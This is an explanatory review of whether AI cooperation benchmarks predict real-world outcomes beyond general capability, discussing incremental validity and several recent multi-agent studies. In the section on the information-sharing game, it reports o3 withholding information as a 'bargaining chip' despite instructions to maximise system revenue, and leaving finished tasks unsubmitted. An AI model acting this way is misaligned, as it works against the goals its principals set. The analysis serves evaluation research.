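# Real-world outcomes for testing AI cooperation benchmarks, and why they are scarce

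## What a real-world test of a cooperation score requires

A cooperation benchmark scores how an AI system coordinates, negotiates, shares or keeps agreements with other agents or people. Such tests matter because firms have started to give work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks with little supervision. Much of that work involves others, such as a supplier, a colleague or another firm's agent.

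A firm choosing an agent of this kind can already consult the results that developers publish on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. A model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others, and what the tests measure in common is called general capability. The firm therefore needs to know whether a cooperation score helps predict how the agent will do with other agents or people, once the general scores are taken into account.

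A cooperation score may well tell a buyer nothing beyond a general capability score, which the buyer could look up for free. A more capable model will probably play a bargaining game better simply because it follows the rules and gets the sums right. Testing whether the cooperation score adds anything requires comparing both scores with some outcome outside the test, such as whether deals held up or whether partners came back. Psychologists call the outcome that a score should predict a *criterion*. There are plenty of cooperation scores, but hardly anyone has measured a criterion that could check them.

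### Incremental validity

Psychologists use the term *incremental validity* for the improvement in predicting an outcome when a new score is added to the scores already available. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the idea to Lee Sechrest, who proposed it in 1963. Sechrest thought that beating chance was far too low a bar for a test used on pupils, patients or job applicants. The test also had to beat whatever people could easily learn without it, from a short case history, a few biographical facts or a brief interview, and ideally simpler and cheaper tests as well. For AI models, the easily available information is the general benchmark scores, which usually exist before anybody runs a cooperation test.

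The idea has had most influence in hiring, which Hunsley and Meyer attribute to employers having clear outcomes to predict (who does the job well, who quits) and losing money when they predict badly. General cognitive ability plays the same role in hiring as general capability does for AI models. In a 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation between ability tests and job performance at 0.51. Adding a work sample, in which the applicant does part of the job, raised the combined correlation to 0.63. Sackett (2023) notes that they treated ability as the starting point and valued every other predictor by what it added. Sackett also reports much lower correlations for ability, 0.31 from a reanalysis of twentieth-century data and 0.22 from studies done this century. If ability predicts performance that much less well, the gains calculated on top of it need recalculating too.

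A cooperation score could correlate with real-world outcomes yet add nothing to existing measures, as happened with some tests of emotional intelligence. *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (Joseph, Jin and colleagues, 2015) found that the popular "mixed" questionnaires correlated 0.29 with supervisors' ratings of performance, but added nothing (a coefficient of −0.02) after controls for personality, mental ability and other overlapping measures. *Does Leadership Still Not Need Emotional Intelligence?* (Dasborough, Ashkanasy and colleagues) notes that a separate test of emotional ability kept a coefficient of 0.19 in the same analysis.

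### What a second score adds

The usual way to measure what a new score adds is to predict the outcome from the old scores, predict it again with the new score included, and compare the two values of R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the scores account for. Wuensch (2013), in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, gives an example using student ratings of 50 university classes. Five predictors together account for about 76% of the variation in how students rated the lectures overall. Removing the instructor's teaching skill lowers the figure to 57%, so teaching skill accounts for about 18 percentage points that the other four predictors don't. Removing exam quality instead lowers it by less than half a point.

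With only two predictors the whole thing fits in one formula:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between general capability and the outcome, r₂ is the correlation between the cooperation score and the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores. The formula adds r₁² and r₂², then corrects the sum for the overlap between the two scores.

In an invented example, capability correlates 0.6 with the outcome, so it accounts for 0.36 of the variation by itself, and the cooperation score correlates 0.5 with the outcome. If the two scores correlate 0.7 with each other, the numerator is 0.36 + 0.25 − 0.42 = 0.19, the denominator is 0.51, and R² is about 0.37. The cooperation score adds roughly one percentage point. If the two scores correlate only 0.16, R² is 0.514 / 0.974, or about 0.53, and the cooperation score adds about 17 points. It correlates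 0.5 with the outcome in both cases, but in the first the buyer already had more of that information from the capability score.

| Cooperation score's correlation with the outcome | Its correlation with capability | R² from both scores | Gain over capability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.36 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | none |

The 0.42 in the table is 0.6 times 0.7, the correlation a cooperation score would have with a real outcome if it were connected to that outcome only through capability. A benchmark that correlates 0.42 with success in deployment would look good in a paper, but the result may show nothing about cooperation if the analysis leaves out general capability.

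The bottom row shows a score that is unrelated to both capability and the outcome. Such a score doesn't help predict the outcome, and its low correlation with general benchmarks is no evidence that it is useful, since random numbers would also have a low correlation. A score that is unrelated to the outcome but correlated with capability can sometimes improve the prediction, an effect statisticians call suppression. Revelle's textbook chapter *Multiple correlation and multiple regression* gives the example of applicants for stockbroker jobs. Their self-reported need for achievement correlated 0.3 with success, and their self-reported anxiety correlated zero, yet adding anxiety raised R² from 0.09 to 0.12. This is probably because applicants who admit to being anxious are also honest in their other answers, so the anxiety score helps correct the achievement score for boasting. Revelle adds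 that suppression happens infrequently, so developers can't count on it to make a cooperation benchmark useful.

Hunsley and Meyer admit that there are few guidelines for how big a gain is worth having. They suggest taking the square root of the gain in R², and treat 0.30 as ideal for a second predictor and 0.15 to 0.20 as respectable for a third. By that standard, the first row of the table (0.11) is weak and the second (0.41) is excellent. They also insist on the order in which predictors enter the analysis, which for AI models means entering general capability first and the cooperation score second. Any predictive power that the two share is then credited to capability. This rule is strict, but it matches the buyer's situation.

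### What recent work asks of AI benchmarks

Researchers who evaluate AI have lately been borrowing from the same psychological literature, mostly because they are unhappy with their benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that researchers report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself, so that a model that does well on a set of maths problems is said to "have" mathematical reasoning. That inference can fail in many ways. Test questions leak into training data, annotators mark wrong answers as right, companies selectively publish favourable results, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score drastically. Kearns cites position papers, several from 2024 and 2025, arguing that benchmark designers should justify the link between the score and what they claim to measure, which psychologists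 call construct validity.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives a procedure for justifying inferences from benchmark scores. It argues that a score at best measures performance on a specific dataset and problem. If the test items are a large enough random sample and the developers kept them out of training, the score also supports a claim about new items of the same sort. Any broader claim needs extra assumptions. The researcher has to define the inference, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then limit the inference to what the evidence supports. The inference from "this model shares well in a test game" to "this model will work well with our suppliers" goes far beyond new items of the same sort.

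Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework also applies to failed predictions. One of their case studies is a sociology challenge in which every model predicted young people's life outcomes badly. They say researchers have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a small sample or missing information, before concluding that lives are unpredictable. Similarly, if a cooperation score fails to predict an outcome, the score might be worthless, or the outcome might be too noisy for any score to predict.

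*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to demanding real-world outcomes for systems of several agents. It counts agreement with those outcomes as part of what makes an assessment valid, alongside consistency and measuring what it claims to measure. It recommends testing in stages, from simulation towards real exposure, and comparing the results with suitable baselines. This is sensible advice for an organisation that controls all the agents involved and wants to manage risk. But whether a cooperation score beats the general scores is a more specific question, and testing it requires more specific conditions.

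### Five requirements

A study can answer the buyer's question properly if it meets these five:

1. The outcome comes from outside the test.
2. The outcome reflects cooperation, and not only what one agent gained.
3. The researchers know which model runs each agent.
4. The data cover enough independent models, and those models differ from one another.
5. The researchers have measured general capability or held it constant.

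An outcome is outside the test if the benchmark's own tasks and scoring played no part in producing it. Many studies will have to settle for a *proxy criterion*, an outcome from a simulation or a laboratory that stands in for the real one. This is better than nothing, but someone then has to show that the proxy predicts the real outcome. A more serious problem arises when the score and the outcome come from the same source. Dasborough and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 62 samples in which emotional intelligence correlated 0.59 with leadership when people rated themselves on both, and 0.12 when the ratings came from separate sources. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to have the same language model grade both the benchmark transcripts and the conversations from deployment. The model's biases would affect both sets of grades, and the resulting correlation would look like prediction.

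This is a close relative of *criterion contamination*, which is variation in an outcome that comes from something other than the quality the outcome should reflect. In the classic example, teachers rate how intelligent their pupils are after they have seen the pupils' IQ scores. The ratings then agree nicely with the IQ test, because the test helped to produce them. A firm could do the same thing without noticing, by sending its friendliest customers to the model with the best cooperation score. (Contamination in Kearns's sense, where test questions leak into training data, is a different problem. It corrupts the score, whereas criterion contamination corrupts the outcome.)

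In markets, the most common source of contamination is probably profit. Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle for its principal, the person or firm it acts for. The seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, so any deal creates a joint surplus of $40, the total gain to both sides however they divide it. One agent settles at $80 every time and makes $20 for its principal. Another holds out for $98 and loses half its deals, so it makes $19 on average. The two agents earn nearly the same profit, but the second produces only half as much joint surplus. A principal may reasonably care mostly about profit, but a researcher can't use profit alone to test whether a cooperation score predicts cooperation.

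Skill at the task itself also affects the outcome. If a pub-quiz pair answers 42 questions out of 50 but one of them gets 41 alone, the high score isn't good evidence of teamwork. The 41 is a *solo baseline*, a measure of how well a person or model does the same task alone, which lets a researcher separate skill at the task from skill at working with others. Without one, a strong model with a useless partner looks like a good collaborator. Solo results can't replace a test of the group, though. Reid and colleagues warn that a set of agents can fail together even when each is safe alone. Some tasks, such as haggling, have no solo version. For those, the researcher has to test the parts of the job that one agent can do, such as working out what an offer is worth, or rely more on the measure of general capability.

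Benchmarks score models, so a researcher can match an outcome to a score only by knowing which model runs each agent. Records of real activity mostly log accounts, products or firms instead. Reid and colleagues define an agent as a model plus the software around it, including tools, memory and communication protocols, so two agents on the same model can behave quite differently. The researcher therefore needs the name and version of the model, and ideally a description of the surrounding software.

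The sample size in this kind of study is the number of models. Ten thousand deals by a single model still yield only one cooperation score and one average outcome to compare it with, and five versions from the same developer, trained on much the same data, count as fewer than five independent cases. The models also have to differ in how well they cooperate, or there is nothing to predict. With few models, R² tends to overstate how well outcomes can be predicted, because the method picks the weights that best fit the sample and part of that fit is luck. Revelle's chapter warns that R² is likely to shrink in a new sample.

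Controlling for general capability is hard, even though many general scores exist, because the analysis can only control for capability as well as it has been measured. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulate a summer in which swimming pool deaths and ice cream sales rise together because heat increases both. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, the correlation between ice cream sales and deaths fell from 0.49 to −0.02. When they instead controlled for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, it fell only to 0.33 and stayed statistically significant. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and ice cream sales falsely appeared to help predict deaths 92% of the time.

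A "cooperation" benchmark that measures only general capability, with some random error of its own, could still appear to improve prediction. If true capability correlates 0.75 with the outcome, and the general benchmark and the "cooperation" benchmark each correlate 0.8 with true capability, then both benchmarks correlate 0.6 with the outcome and 0.64 with each other. By the formula above, adding the fake cooperation score raises R² from 0.36 to 0.44, which is higher than for the genuine score in the first row of the table. More data makes false positives more common, because the capability that the general benchmark missed is easier to detect in a larger sample. In Westfall and Yarkoni's figures, the error rate is 7% to 12% with 30 cases, against the nominal 5%, and reaches 76% in the worst of their large-sample examples. A study of AI models will have few cases, so it may avoid false significance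 and still report an inflated gain.

Averaging several broad benchmarks gives a more reliable measure of capability, because their separate errors partly cancel. Another option is to compare models whose general scores are about equal. The cooperation score may still improve predictions after either step. Hunsley and Meyer, following Sechrest, accept that someone who only wants better predictions can welcome an improvement that comes from more reliable measurement. This applies to a buyer, but a researcher who claims that cooperation is separate from capability can't use such an improvement as evidence.

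Research on human abilities suggests also checking whether a cooperation score improves predictions of joint work more than predictions of solo work. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, a meta-analysis, reviews evidence that tests of reasoning about people help predict good relationships and better results in people-centred college courses, even after accounting for verbal, quantitative and spatial ability, but do not add to predictions for science and engineering courses. The paper acknowledges that extra reliable measurement could still explain such gains. Still, if a cooperation score captured only general capability that other tests missed, it ought to improve predictions of joint and solo work about equally. A researcher could check this with both kinds of outcome for the same models.

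## Cooperation scores that do not follow general capability

Several groups have published cooperation scores that don't seem to rise and fall with general capability. If they did, they would add little to what capability already predicts. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) makes the boldest claim, reporting that some strong models do badly at helping others even when they lose nothing by helping.

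### Sharing that costs nothing

Their test runs ten copies of one language model as agents in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, spread among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces, most of which other agents hold. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. A public directory shows who holds each piece, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy.

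An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it hands in itself, so sending a piece to another agent does not affect its own earnings. But the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best strategy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and hand in tasks as soon as they are ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average, which serves as the ceiling.

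Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest, at 78.9% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 scored 16.9%, while o3-mini, a smaller and generally weaker model, scored 50.4%.

A low total could mean that the agents refused to share, or that they were bad at asking for what they needed and submitting their tasks. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software asked every holder for every missing piece, so the agents mainly had to reply. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right things and submit their tasks.

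| Model | Normal play | Requests automated (tests sharing) | Replies automated (tests asking and submitting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
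| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

o3 is the most striking case. It reached 94.9% when it could count on getting answers, so it plainly understood the job, but only 15.2% when the result depended on its own replies. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem: it shared readily and was poor at asking and submitting. A firm looking only at the normal-play column would see two weak models and miss that they need different fixes.

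The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and o3's notes support the idea that it was withholding information on purpose. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game gave agents nothing to bargain over. A keyword search found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes, and in none of the notes from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

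The evidence on o3-mini is much weaker. Its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when its requests were automated, although removing one source of failure should have left output unchanged or raised it. In normal play, o3-mini had answered 94.6% of requests, and the keyword search flagged just 0.1% of its notes. The many automatic requests seem to have changed how the model behaved, perhaps by overwhelming it, rather than exposed an existing reluctance. GPT-5-mini's output also fell, by half, in this condition.

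Nor does the sharing test isolate sharing completely, because the agents still had to hand in their own work. With requests automated, o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, against 100% when replies were automatic. Some of its shortfall was therefore finished work that it never handed in. The scoring also magnifies small lapses. o3 answered about 62% of the automated requests, and if each piece of a task arrives 62% of the time, all four arrive together only about 15% of the time. (Agents could get a piece later or from someone else, so the real odds were kinder than this.)

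### What eight models can show

Yadav and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation between these ratings and the normal-play results was 0.16 (p = 0.71), and the researchers concluded that capability does not predict cooperation.

Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, fairly strongly negative, or zero. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.71 to be statistically significant. If the true value were 0.6, a sample of this size would still show a correlation of 0.16 or lower about 12% of the time. The models also aren't really independent, since four come from OpenAI and two from Google.

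The correlation also uses normal-play output, which isn't a clean cooperation score because it mixes willingness to share with skill at asking and submitting. The two automated conditions allow a comparison of sharing and skill within the task itself. Across the eight models, the two right-hand columns of the table correlate at about −0.17, so models that were good at asking and submitting were not noticeably better at sharing. This fits the paper's argument, but the interval is just as wide, and the doubts about the automated requests apply here too.

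The gaps between individual models are better evidence than the correlation. o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were both flagship models in 2025, but Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 161 tasks per run and o3 completed 34, with margins of error of about three tasks over five runs each. Any general capability they shared did not give them similar scores here.

o3-mini's often-quoted lead over o3 is probably also real, though the paper's figures conflict. The main results list 102.8 tasks per run for o3-mini, but an appendix table on the private notes lists 27.2, which would put it below o3. The 27.2 looks like the outlier, because o3-mini also finished far ahead of o3 in games of 10 and 30 rounds and in a version with 20 agents.

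Small changes to the instructions or payoffs changed the scores a lot. When Yadav and colleagues paid the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared, o3's output nearly tripled. When they spelled out the best strategy in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 rose from fourth place to first, just ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro. A firm deploying these models would write its own instructions, and it's not obvious which version of the test would best match its situation. Nobody has checked, as the study measured no outcomes outside the game.

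### The same maze, alone and in pairs

The information game needs several agents, so it has no true solo version. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, chose a task that a model can also do by itself, which is finding a route through a maze. They tested 32 models on small 6×6 grids under these conditions:

- one model with the full map
- one model with two copies of the map, each hiding about half the cells, which together show everything
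- two copies of a model, each with one of the incomplete maps
- two different models, each with one of the incomplete maps (for a selection of the 32)

In the paired versions, both agents have to agree on each move, and they have 50 turns to reach the goal. They get no instructions on how to describe the maze to each other. Another language model reads the conversation and extracts the route they agreed on, and the researchers check that route against the real maze. The score is (a − b) / a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal when the agents' valid route ends. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair ends two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

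Half the models solved nearly every maze when they worked alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with the two incomplete maps. Nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than they had alone. GPT-5 did only slightly worse, scoring 0.99 in pairs, and o3 scored 0.88. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39, and only 1% of its pairs reached the goal.

The solo results show that GPT-4.1-mini can solve mazes of this size, so the score of 0.39 doesn't reflect a general inability to solve them. The test in which a single model gets two incomplete maps shows how much of the loss comes from having to combine information. The rest comes from the difficulty of working through a conversation with someone who sees something different.

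Some of the failures are ones people make too. In one game between two copies of grok-3, one agent gave coordinates as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The mix-up wasn't immediately obvious because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. o3, by contrast, began by defining a coordinate system, stating where it was and asking for the cells it couldn't see. Across 53 pairings, a measure of how well the agents established this kind of common ground had a correlation of 0.69 with the maze score.

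Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a distinct capability that current training doesn't capture well. Their solo baseline makes this more convincing than a paired score alone would, but the baseline is too easy to confirm it. If most models can solve a 6×6 maze alone, their solo scores cluster near the top and don't show differences in skill. On larger mazes, with the information split over two maps, most models' solo scores dropped drastically, while GPT-5 and o3 still did well up to 12×12. Those two were also among the best in pairs on the small mazes, so the paired scores may partly reflect differences in ordinary maze-solving ability that the 6×6 solo test didn't reveal.

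The paired scores may also follow general capability fairly closely. Larger models and those trained to reason at length tended to do better, with some exceptions. For example, grok-3 scored 0.41, far below the smaller grok-3-mini at 0.90. The study mainly compares paired scores with solo maze-solving, so it doesn't show how much of the paired score broad benchmarks would account for.

A model's score also depended heavily on its partner. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.90 with grok-3-mini when grok-3-mini spoke first. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. A test that only pairs a model with itself would not measure these differences, and an agent in a real market will often deal with someone else's model.

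Sonnet 4's score is low partly because its two copies sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the rules arguably allowed but the scoring software couldn't handle. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) uses a similar maze but requires each model to put its next move after a fixed marker, which should make the moves easier to extract.

### High scores without cooperation

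A cooperation score can also differ from general capability because the test rewards something other than cooperation. In the Melting Pot contest, teams submitted agents that had to get along with the organisers' unfamiliar agents in small two-dimensional game worlds. The submissions were game-playing programs rather than chatbots, some of them trained by trial and error and at least one written by hand. Each team's score was the average reward its agents collected over 51 scenarios they hadn't seen before.

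Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, went back to the results to ask what the winners had been good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. After dropping duplicate labels and those that didn't go with lower scores, Tešić and colleagues had seven left. They then modelled an entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one per label:

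factor = θ if the scenario calls for that kind of cooperation, ρ if it doesn't

Here θ is the entry's estimated ability at that kind of cooperation, and ρ, the "base chance", is how well the entry does when a demand is absent. For example, an entry with a ρ of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6 would have an expected score of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that calls for no cooperation. If the scenario called for reciprocity alone, the expected score would be 0.6 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.44.

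Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did well where cooperation wasn't needed. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities in reciprocity and convention-following than some entries that beat them. The organisers had reported that the winner used a hand-written strategy tailored to the individual game worlds. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that leading teams exploited a gap in the evaluation by gaining much of their edge from scenarios that didn't reward cooperation, but they have no direct evidence of what the teams intended.

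The ability estimates are rough. Some labels applied to only a handful of scenarios, and the model ignored differences between the game worlds, which could easily affect the scores. The analysis predicts held-out results reasonably well for some entries, but those results are mostly further episodes of the same scenarios, so they don't test whether the ability profiles predict anything elsewhere. The analysis does show that a contest built to measure cooperation can rank an entry first for other reasons, and that the average score alone won't reveal this.

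### Reasoning and defection

Results from the information game suggested that strong models may cooperate less. Research on social dilemmas, where each player gains by letting others make the sacrifice, seemed to support this. In 2025, Li and Shirado, and separately Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reported that models built for stronger reasoning cooperated less in these games.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a slightly different pattern when six models played four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In its version of that game, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. In one-off games, the recent models nearly always defected, both "with and without reasoning enabled", as Tewolde puts it in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. The exception was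 GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Step-by-step reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the researchers speculate that even the non-reasoning models may have learned from text that reasoning models produced.

This differs from o3's failure because the two studies gave models different goals. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, which in a one-off prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Yadav and colleagues told theirs to maximise everyone's revenue. A model that followed instructions perfectly would therefore defect in the first test and share everything in the second. GPT-4o's cooperation also doesn't look especially principled, since it sometimes worked out the best action and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

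The ranking changed when the researchers altered the rules so that cooperating could earn a model more points. They let the models play the same partner repeatedly, see a partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that moved points between players. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.072 with no such arrangement to 0.801 with contracts. GPT-4o, an older model and the most cooperative in the one-off games, came last under both contracts and mediation. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, and switching its reasoning on or off made little difference. GPT-4o's place among the six models could therefore be first or near the bottom, depending on which of these results the "cooperation score" includes.

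Even the contract scores partly measure something other than cooperation. An agent's own payoff is a poor guide to how much value it helped create, as with the bicycle seller who holds out for $98. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Full cooperation produces the largest total in these games, so the extra points came at the other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts were available.

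Nearly all current models get the same score on the one-off games, which is a more basic problem with using them as a predictor. Tewolde presents the results as a starting point and leaves applications in markets of AI agents to future work.

### Two scores for the same model

These results are decent evidence that a cooperation score can differ from general capability, but much weaker evidence that the scores measure one thing called cooperation. o3 was among the best models in the paired mazes and among the worst in the information game. Claude Sonnet 4 was second-best in the information game and mediocre in the mazes, even if faulty scoring explains part of that. Across the six models with scores in both papers' tables, the correlation between normal-play output and the paired maze score is about 0.19. With so few models, this correlation provides almost no information, and it doesn't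 show that the tests agree.

A model's scores on the two tasks might differ because the tasks give it different incentives. In the maze, neither agent can reach the goal without the other, so explaining things clearly helps both. In the information game, an agent gets nothing back for sending a piece of information, so a model that treats information as something to trade will do badly however clearly it writes. Both kinds of cooperation could matter to a firm, perhaps in different jobs.

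The two benchmarks rank o3 and Sonnet 4 in opposite orders, and none of these studies collected the real-world outcomes that could show which ranking a firm should use to choose between the two models.

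## Economic games as predictors of how AI teams perform

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) checked cooperation scores against a separate outcome, which the studies above didn't do. They had language models play six short games from behavioural economics, then had teams of agents running on the same models write scientific reports. They tested whether play in the games predicted report quality after controlling for general capability. This is probably the closest published attempt at the test a buyer needs.

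Economic games are appealing as predictors because they use few tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). A model needs only tens of tokens to make its choices in a game, or hundreds if it reasons at length first, and about 20 plays give a fairly stable estimate. A single run of the report-writing task used between 33,000 and 668,000 tokens, depending on the model. If the games worked as predictors, a firm could screen dozens of models with fewer tokens than one realistic trial uses.

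### Six games

The study covers 41 models from 12 families. All are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model so anyone can run it. In the standard set-up, two groups of five players play a game, and the model's score is its average behaviour.

In the weakest-link game, each player picks an effort level from 0 to 10. The payoff is twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus the player's own effort. If all ten players choose 10, each gets 20 − 10 = 10 points. If one of them chooses 4 instead, that player gets 8 − 4 = 4 points and the other nine get 8 − 10 = −2. Everyone does best when all choose high effort, but this requires each player to trust the other nine.

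The other five games test different kinds of cooperation:

| Game | What a player decides | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | How much to take (0 to 10) from a pool of 100 tokens. Whatever remains triples, and the players share it equally | Taking a token gains the taker 0.7 but costs the group 2 |
| Shared pool with punishment | The same, and then whether to pay 1 token to remove 2 from another player | Punishing over-users costs the punisher |
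| Collective risk | How much to give in each of ten rounds. If the total stays under 100, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings | Each player would rather that others met the target |
| O-ring | How much to withdraw (0 to 10) from a pool to use in production | One idle worker ruins the team's output, but heavy use drains the pool |
| Public goods | Whether to keep tokens, put them in a group pool that doubles them, or put them in a pool for everyone that multiplies them by 1.5 | A token in the group pool creates 2 but returns only 0.4 to the giver |

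The scores don't seem to depend on the exact wording of the prompts, since a rephrased set produced almost the same behaviour. But some of the prompts in the paper's appendix are inconsistent. In one, players are split into two groups of five but have seven other participants, and in another, a group has eight members although the game has ten players in two groups. If the models were given these numbers, those that detected the inconsistencies might have played differently from those that didn't.

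Many of the smaller models hardly adapted to the games. They chose nearly maximum effort in the weakest-link game (9.9 to 10), but also took nearly the maximum from the shared pool (9.5 to 10). In the collective-risk game they gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round, when about one token each would have met the target. Kumar and colleagues describe these models as failing to distinguish between the games and defaulting to extremes. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 took about half as much from the pool and contributed close to the amount needed to meet the target.

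This makes it harder to interpret the scores as a measure of a model's disposition to cooperate. A model that answers "10" to everything looks very trusting in one game and greedy in another, even though it may not have understood either. Telling the games apart takes comprehension, which is part of general capability.

### Reports written under a shared budget

For the outcome, Kumar and colleagues built a small simulated research group with four teams. One team prepares the data, one builds a statistical model, one evaluates it, and one writes the paper. Each team has two or three agents, who can run code, send messages to other teams, ask another team to redo its work, and save files for later teams. Each of the four tasks has a synthetic dataset, so the researchers know what a good analysis should find. In the ecology task, for example, the agents should report the correct number of species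 and the ecosystem's sudden shift.

Each team spends from a single budget of $0.50 to $10. The software charges for every token, warns agents to be brief when 30% of the money remains, and tells them to finish at once when 15% remains. The researchers also varied team size, whether agents could see the budget, and whether the prompt asked agents to think about what others know and want (theory-of-mind prompting). These settings give up to 240 conditions per model. Running them all would have cost too much, so the researchers sampled about 3,500 combinations of model and condition, usually running each five times.

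An AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each report from 1 to 5 on three things, which the analysis puts on a scale from 0 to 1:

- accuracy: whether the report found the true patterns in the data
- quality: whether the methods were sound and the report gave specific results
- completeness: whether all seven expected sections had real content

The judge didn't take part in the games, and game scores depend on numerical choices, so the same grader's biases can't have affected both the game scores and the report grades. Two human experts also graded 50 of the reports. They agreed closely with each other on completeness and quality (kappas of 0.89 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on accuracy (0.54). The judge's grades differed from the humans' by 0.68 to 0.82 of a point on average, which is tolerable for comparing averages over many reports but large for a five-point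 scale. A second AI judge's grades correlated 0.88 with the first's on quality but only 0.59 on accuracy. Graders therefore agreed least on accuracy, the grade that matters most to someone who wants correct science.

### What the games predicted

The analysis predicts each grade from a model's six game scores, the conditions of the run, and several controls for capability. Two controls are the model's scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The others are the model's size and whether it is a "thinking" variant, which reasons at length before answering. The October 2026 revision added MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

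The coefficients below come from the first version (April 2026), which analysed 34 models and 1,462 conditions. Each is the difference in grade associated with a score one standard deviation higher, with all other predictors held constant. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | 0.048* | 0.091* | 0.150* |
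| Collective-risk contribution | 0.000 | 0.012* | −0.004 |
| O-ring withdrawal | −0.008* | −0.146* | −0.216* |
| Taking from the shared pool | −0.022 | 0.827* | 0.748* |
| Taking when others can punish | −0.006 | −0.632* | −0.578* |
| Public-goods score | −0.041* | 0.321* | 0.001 |
| IFEval | 0.002 | 0.098* | 0.122* |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.001 | −0.122* | −0.225* |
| Size (logarithm) | 0.015* | 0.057* | 0.057* |
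| Thinking variant | −0.013* | −0.004 | 0.021 |

Effort in the weakest-link game is the best evidence that the games predict performance, because it is associated with better reports on all three grades. The public-goods score is associated with higher quality but lower accuracy. Models that take more from the shared pool write reports of higher quality and completeness, which is unexpected if taking less is supposed to be the cooperative choice. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because these models produce more at each stage.

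The revised paper, which covers 41 models, concludes in its abstract that cooperative disposition is "a distinct, measurable property of LLMs not reducible to general ability". The body of the paper is more careful. It notes that each model has only one score per game, so the scores vary only between models, and that more capable models may both play and write better. It therefore calls the result a predictive association and doesn't claim that cooperation caused the better reports.

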